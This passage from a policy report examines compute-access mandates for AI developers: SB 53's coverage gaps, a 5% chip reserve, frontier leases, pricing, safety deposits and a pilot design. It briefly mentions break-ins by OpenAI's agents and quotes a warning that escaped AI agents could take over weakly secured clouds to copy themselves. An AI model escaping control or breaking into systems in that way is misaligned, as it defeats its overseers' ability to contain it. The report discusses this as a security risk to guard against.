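A newcomer that offered its model in Europe would face the full set of safety duties there while California still treated it as small. If it stayed out of Europe, it could train a model as powerful as the leaders' without having to publish a framework in California.

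California may yet close this gap. According to Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, one of the choices the state faces in putting SB 53 into practice is which companies the law should cover. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI, which had originally opposed the law, asked the state to strengthen it after break-ins by the company's agents. An established company also has a commercial reason to want stricter rules if they apply to its smaller rivals, though that wouldn't make the rules wrong.

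### Whether laws or leases spread practice better

Anthropic's documents are the best sign that laws change what companies write. Its own safety policy uses "catastrophic" for the most extreme outcomes, such as threats to human existence. In March 2026 it also had a separate compliance framework, which uses SB 53's thresholds of fifty deaths or $1 billion in damage. The law seems to have made Anthropic write down how it handles smaller disasters than its own policy covers. OpenAI's framework, last updated in April 2025, before SB 53 passed, addresses harm to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

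Google DeepMind and Meta also revised their frameworks in April 2026, as American and European deadlines approached. But all five companies had published a framework before SB 53 became law, so the law doesn't explain why they first did so. The Seoul commitments are a likelier cause, at least for Meta and xAI. Mistral signed the same commitments but published no framework, so signing didn't ensure that a company would follow through. Mistral also came last in the index despite being based in the EU, so the EU's strict rules hadn't yet made much difference by June.

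Laws still have two large advantages over lease conditions. They apply wherever the developer trains, including on its own chips, and they remain in force after a lease ends. A lease condition would not have applied to xAI in 2025. SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a framework and makes it an offence to ignore it. The other routes can make developers follow their frameworks only if the provider is willing to investigate its customers.

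The American Enterprise Institute thinks regulation should start with mandated transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. This approach is weak because each company writes the commitments it must keep. xAI's thresholds would give a prosecutor very little to enforce, since no decision depends on them, and a new developer with good legal advice might write similar ones. The EU code is better in this respect because it requires measurable thresholds, provided that someone checks them.

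The advantage of lease conditions is that they can apply from a customer's first chip, before the customer earns $500 million. A provider can also switch off a cluster much faster than a state can win a lawsuit, and it can bind a foreign tenant that no American state could easily fine. Lease conditions are therefore best used narrowly. They could require anyone who takes a frontier-sized cluster under the mandate to meet the framework duties of a large developer, whatever its revenue. A public official would judge the framework, and the provider would check only that the official had approved it.

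Without such a condition, an American newcomer would probably still publish a framework, as Meta and xAI did, because customers and investors would expect one. Judging by the companies founded in 2023, the framework would probably be weak, and nobody outside the company would know whether its staff followed it.

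## Setting the terms of access and checking the results

Three different laws would count as compute access mandates, and they would help different companies and fail in different ways. A nondiscrimination duty would entitle similar customers to equal terms. A small-grants reserve would set aside 5% of a provider's compute and divide it among a hundred users. A frontier lease would give one new developer a cluster big enough to compete with the leaders, provided the developer met safety rules.

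### What 5% of one provider's compute would buy

Google has the largest fleet of AI chips, equivalent to about 5 million H100s at the end of 2025, or roughly a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). A 5% reserve would equal about 250,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 246 million H100-hours.

| | Whole reserve as one block | One of 100 grants |
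|---|---|---|
| Chips (H100-equivalents) | 250,000 | 2,500 |
| Chip-hours a year | 2.19 billion | 21.9 million |
| Time to repeat Grok 4's training | 41 days | 11 years |
| Time to repeat Apertus's training | 20 hours | 12 weeks |

An 11-year training run would be impractical. Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, because a developer that starts later can use better chips and methods. In nine months a grant would supply about 16 million chip-hours, a fifteenth of what was used to train Grok 4. The reserve would therefore support a hundred projects about the size of Sarvam's in India but no frontier developer.

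The figure of 41 days for the whole block is also misleading, because it covers only the final run. Denain and Wu (2026) found in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final runs took 9.6% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at the Chinese developer Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax. Producing Grok 4 with all the experiments behind it would occupy the block for fourteen months at OpenAI's ratio and six months at MiniMax's. A newcomer may need closer to six months because it can copy some of what the leaders have learned, but three companies are too few to establish that.

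Frontier training runs have also grown since Grok 4. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes a guess by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that Anthropic's Mythos took around 10²⁷ calculations, twice Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4. At MiniMax's lean ratio, a run that size would need all 250,000 chips for a year. The start-up's request for 100,000 chips for four months, or 288 million chip-hours, is therefore too small. It would cover one run like Grok 4's and leave hardly any chip-hours for experiments.

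A fixed percentage would also lose value. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown 5 times a year, while the computing power of newly sold chips has grown 2.5 times a year. If Google's fleet grew as fast as chip sales, 5% of it would cover half as much of a frontier training run each year as it did the year before.

The law must also specify which compute the 5% is taken from. A reserve of 5% of Google's 5 million H100-equivalents would be 250,000. Epoch AI's best guess is that Google DeepMind uses slightly under half of Google's compute, and excluding that portion would reduce the reserve to about 130,000. Almost 4 million of the 5 million are TPUs, Google's own chips, so a newcomer with software for Nvidia chips would have to adapt it to use them.

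### Likely effects of each mandate

The table lists the most likely effects over about three years, with the level of confidence the evidence supports. The effects listed for the frontier lease apply if the newcomer gets the whole block for a year.

| Effect on | Nondiscrimination duty | Small-grants reserve | Frontier lease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry at the frontier | Probably none (moderate) | None (high) | Perhaps a one-in-seven chance of one developer (low) |
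| Racing | Small, direction unclear (low) | Close to none (moderate) | Small on average, larger if the newcomer is very good or careless (low) |
| Safety practice | Little change (moderate) | More outside research, if some grants go to it (moderate) | Better testing during the lease (moderate), unclear afterwards (low) |
| Providers' investment | Slightly lower if the law bans discounts for commitment (low) | Slightly lower, more so if owners expect the share to rise (low) | Little change if the owner gets market rent (moderate) |

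A nondiscrimination duty would do little for a newcomer that every provider treats equally badly. *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026), a review of smaller AI clouds, describes Nebius, one of the best, as able to serve a whole class of new AI laboratories at "seller's prices". If Nebius charges them all the same high price, it already complies. Established developers would gain more. Whether cheaper compute makes them more careful depends on the safety tax, which has not been measured.

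The small-grants forecast is the safest because it follows mostly from arithmetic. Taking 5% of the chips away from existing customers might raise their costs a little, but that has little influence on how long they test a model. The reserve would be worth about $5.1 billion a year at the March 2026 rent of $2.35 an hour for an H100. Requiring Google to give it away would work like a 5% tax on its compute.

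The one-in-seven chance for a frontier lease is the product of four guesses. We guess an 80% chance that a capable team applies, a 70% chance that it gets a working cluster on time, a 60% chance that it can pay for staff and all other costs, and a 40% chance that its model then comes within six months of the leader, which multiply to 13%. If the four chances were equal, each would have to be about 84% to give even odds. The newcomer would also have a small budget compared with OpenAI, which Epoch AI reports had committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, ten times the value of the block.

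### Choosing the price

Users would most prefer rent set at cost, but it encourages them to take chips they don't need. It is also likely to cause the kind of disputes that telecom regulators had over what an efficient company's costs would be. Adding a risk premium protects the owner only if the regulator can forecast demand.

Market rent needs less forecasting, but the regulator still has to choose which market to use. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* found in May 2026 that hyperscalers listed the same chip at three to six times the lowest prices at smaller clouds. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* warns that customers often don't pay the posted prices, which tend to change only after contract prices have moved. SemiAnalysis bases its own index on a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers, sellers and providers. A regulator could get better price data by demanding the contracts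 themselves. It should probably keep them confidential, because a handful of providers might find it easy to match each other's prices if they could see them.

Under a nondiscrimination duty, the regulator needn't set a price. It could let providers give discounts for longer contracts and advance payment, which help to finance construction, as long as they offered the same discounts to everyone.

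Most university researchers can't pay market rent for compute, so a small-grants reserve needs to be priced near or below cost. The government should then pay the provider the difference between that price and market rent. That would protect investment and show taxpayers what the policy costs.

Market rent with a public guarantee would suit the frontier lease best. Hyperscalers already do something like this for AI developers by signing the lease with a smaller cloud and passing the compute on, so that the cloud can borrow against the hyperscaler's credit. A government could sign for the newcomer in the same way. If the newcomer failed halfway through the year, the government would owe about $2.6 billion at the March 2026 price, minus whatever it earned by renting the chips to someone else.

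### Who goes first in a shortage

In the spring of 2026, customers had booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September, so a mandate that covered only unsold chips would have supplied almost nothing for months. Taking chips from existing customers would be worse, since it could ruin a training run and would make every other contract less reliable.

The regulator could instead take the reserve from new chips as they arrive and from old leases as they expire. Supply grows fast enough for this to work. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. Five percent of that is the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, though not all of Broadcom's chips go to Google.

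If chips still ran short, the regulator could cut every small grant by the same proportion, because most small projects can run for longer. A frontier lease, however, needs a guaranteed date and the full number of chips. Under a nondiscrimination duty, a provider could allocate chips by queue, auction or proportional cuts, as long as its own laboratory followed the same rule.

### Testing, security and incident reports

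A deposit would keep some pressure on the newcomer after the provider no longer had leverage. The newcomer could set aside 5% of the year's rent, about $260 million, and get it back once an official evaluator had tested the final model and confirmed that the newcomer had acted on the results. The tests should take place before staff use the model widely and before its public release. A larger deposit would be a stronger incentive, but it would also keep out more newcomers.

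Security conditions should apply to the provider too. Nanos and colleagues reviewed 77 smaller clouds, and only 19 earned one of their main ratings, which cover reliability and performance as well as security. They also quote Ilya Sutskever, a prominent AI researcher who rents from such clouds, warning that these clouds have "limited cybersecurity" and that escaped AI agents might take one over to run more copies of themselves. A mandate that steered newcomers towards the cheapest small cloud could make it more likely that a model is stolen or escapes.

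The newcomer should report serious incidents to a public official, because its provider may also be its competitor. Reporting an incident shouldn't automatically end the lease. A developer that expected to lose a $5 billion cluster for admitting a break-in would have a strong reason to keep quiet.

Small grants need lighter rules, but they still need some. A grant would supply 21.9 million chip-hours a year. Epoch AI's figures for Grok 4 imply that a user could reach the EU's compute threshold for systemic risk with about 4.9 million chip-hours, while Heim and colleagues' conversion, which assumes less computation per chip-hour, puts it at 13 million. The safety conditions should therefore depend on how much compute a user puts into one model, regardless of the type of organisation.

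### Signs that a mandate is failing

Providers can deliver quickly when they want the customer. In May 2026 Anthropic expected to have all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 site online within the month, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. If a newcomer waited nine months for a cluster that already existed, the provider would need to explain the delay. A long wait for a new site is less suspicious, since gigawatt-scale data centres take about two years to build.

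A provider could also meet its deadline with chips poorly suited to the newcomer's work. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* reported that the site Anthropic leased mixes several types of chip, which made it unsuitable for training Grok, so Anthropic was using it for inference. That arrangement suited both companies, but a provider required to lease would have the same reason to part with its least useful cluster. The newcomer's training jobs would then run much more slowly than the provider's own jobs on a similar number of chips. The law should treat a cluster as delivered only after a test job has run across all of it.

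Front companies are mainly a danger to the small-grants reserve, where forty applicants under one owner could together collect 100,000 chips. Signs of this would include companies registered just after applications opened, shared directors or funders, and heavy data traffic between supposedly unrelated projects. Frontier leases could be abused in a similar way if an established developer finances a newcomer in return for its model. The regulator should therefore check who controls the model's weights as well as who owns the company.

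Users who paid less than the market rate for compute would be tempted to resell it. A user with 2,500 free chips could rent them out for about $51 million a year. By the spring of 2026, SemiAnalysis had heard of tenants subletting parts of their clusters. Brokers' listings and a stream of unrelated users on one grant would be signs of subletting. Subletting puts idle chips to use, though, so it would be better to let users return spare hours to the reserve than to punish them for having any.

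Cancelled construction is the hardest failure to attribute to a mandate. In early 2026, when no mandate existed anywhere, some operators delayed or abandoned new clusters because rising memory prices had made servers more expensive. A fair test would compare providers covered by the mandate with similar providers that aren't. It would also look at chip orders and electricity contracts, because a building finished this year reflects a decision made about two years ago.

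A developer with better automated tests may need fewer days to do the same testing, so evaluators should record which tests it ran and how much compute they used, as well as the number of days. If the days and the coverage both fell, it would be hard to attribute the shorter testing to efficiency.

### What to measure before and after

A regulator should start recording before anyone gets a chip, because several of these figures have no public baseline.

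| Measure | Known starting point | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Developers within six months of the leader | Moonshot about 3 months behind, Amazon about 6 (December 2026) | Small benchmark changes move a company across the line |
| Wait from request to working cluster | About five months for new chips (spring 2026) | Applicants who gave up disappear from the average |
| Price spread for the same chip, term and size | At least 25% at SpaceX (autumn 2026) | List prices differ from contracts |
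| Days of pre-release testing | No consistent public record | Faster tools, or long internal use before testing |
| Releases delayed or changed after an outside test | No consistent public record | Developers may choose easy testers |
| Chips and power ordered, and orders cancelled | Partial estimates only | Memory prices and demand also change orders |

If the mandate caused entry, waiting times or price spreads would fall first. New developers would then train on the chips it supplied and come within six months of the leader. If they had rented chips elsewhere, their entry would be due to the market rather than the mandate. Counting models above a fixed size would be useless for this purpose because the count is expected to rise anyway. Epoch AI projected from existing trends that about 30 models would pass 10²⁶ training calculations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Fixed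 thresholds also become easy to reach very quickly. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that one Microsoft site could train 23 models of GPT-4's size every month.

Racing would show up as less testing at the established developers, and the timing of the cuts would help to explain them. If a developer cut its tests soon after its rent fell, while every newcomer was still far behind, cheaper compute would be the more likely cause. Entry would be the more likely cause if the cuts came after a newcomer had come close or overtaken it. If testing shrank just as much at developers with no change in rent and no new close rival, that would suggest the mandate had little to do with it.

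The best evidence that safety practice had spread would be a newcomer that delayed or changed a release because of a test result and kept testing after its lease ended. A rise in published safety frameworks would be weak evidence, especially if the lease required them.

### A pilot with an end date

One provider's 5% would be enough to pilot both the frontier lease and the small grants. On the 2025 figures, half of Google's share would give one new developer 125,000 chips for two years, which is as much compute as the full 250,000 chips would supply in one year. The other half would fund 100 grants of 1,250 chips, each supplying about 11 million chip-hours a year, or twice what Apertus took to train. The regulator would need to recalculate these figures just before applications opened, because Google's fleet and frontier training runs will both have grown.

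For the small grants, the regulator should find at least 200 qualified applicants and choose the winners by lottery, using the losers as a comparison group. If winners had a 25% chance of releasing a model that met a standard set in advance, and losers had a 10% chance, comparing 100 winners with 100 losers would detect the difference about four times in five. Some losers would rent chips elsewhere, and if they did as well as the winners, lack of access hadn't been holding them back.

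A lottery among a few capable teams would also be a fair way to award the frontier lease, but one winner is too few for statistical analysis. The regulator would learn more from records of decisions. For example, minutes showing that an established developer's managers shortened a test because of the newcomer would be more informative than a small change in an average across five companies.

A nondiscrimination duty applies to all of a provider's customers, so testing it requires a comparison between providers. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle could adopt it six months apart, in random order, while Google remained exempt. This should give good evidence about prices, since each provider has many contracts, but much weaker evidence about safety. Customers might also switch providers to get better terms, which would make the comparison less reliable.

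If measurement began in July 2027, access could run from 1 January 2028 to 31 December 2029. The law should fix the share at 5% for the whole period and expire unless the legislature voted to renew it. Owners could then plan around a known obligation. But a large data centre ordered on the first day of access would open at about the time the pilot ended, so the pilot would probably understate how much a permanent mandate would discourage building.

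The legislature should decide in advance what would justify renewal. It might keep the small grants if winners clearly outperformed losers, and offer a second frontier lease only if the first newcomer had come within six months of the leader and passed its safety tests. If a training run were under way on the last day of the lease, the newcomer could have up to 90 more days to finish it, paying market rent. The regulator would keep the deposit until the evaluator had tested the model.
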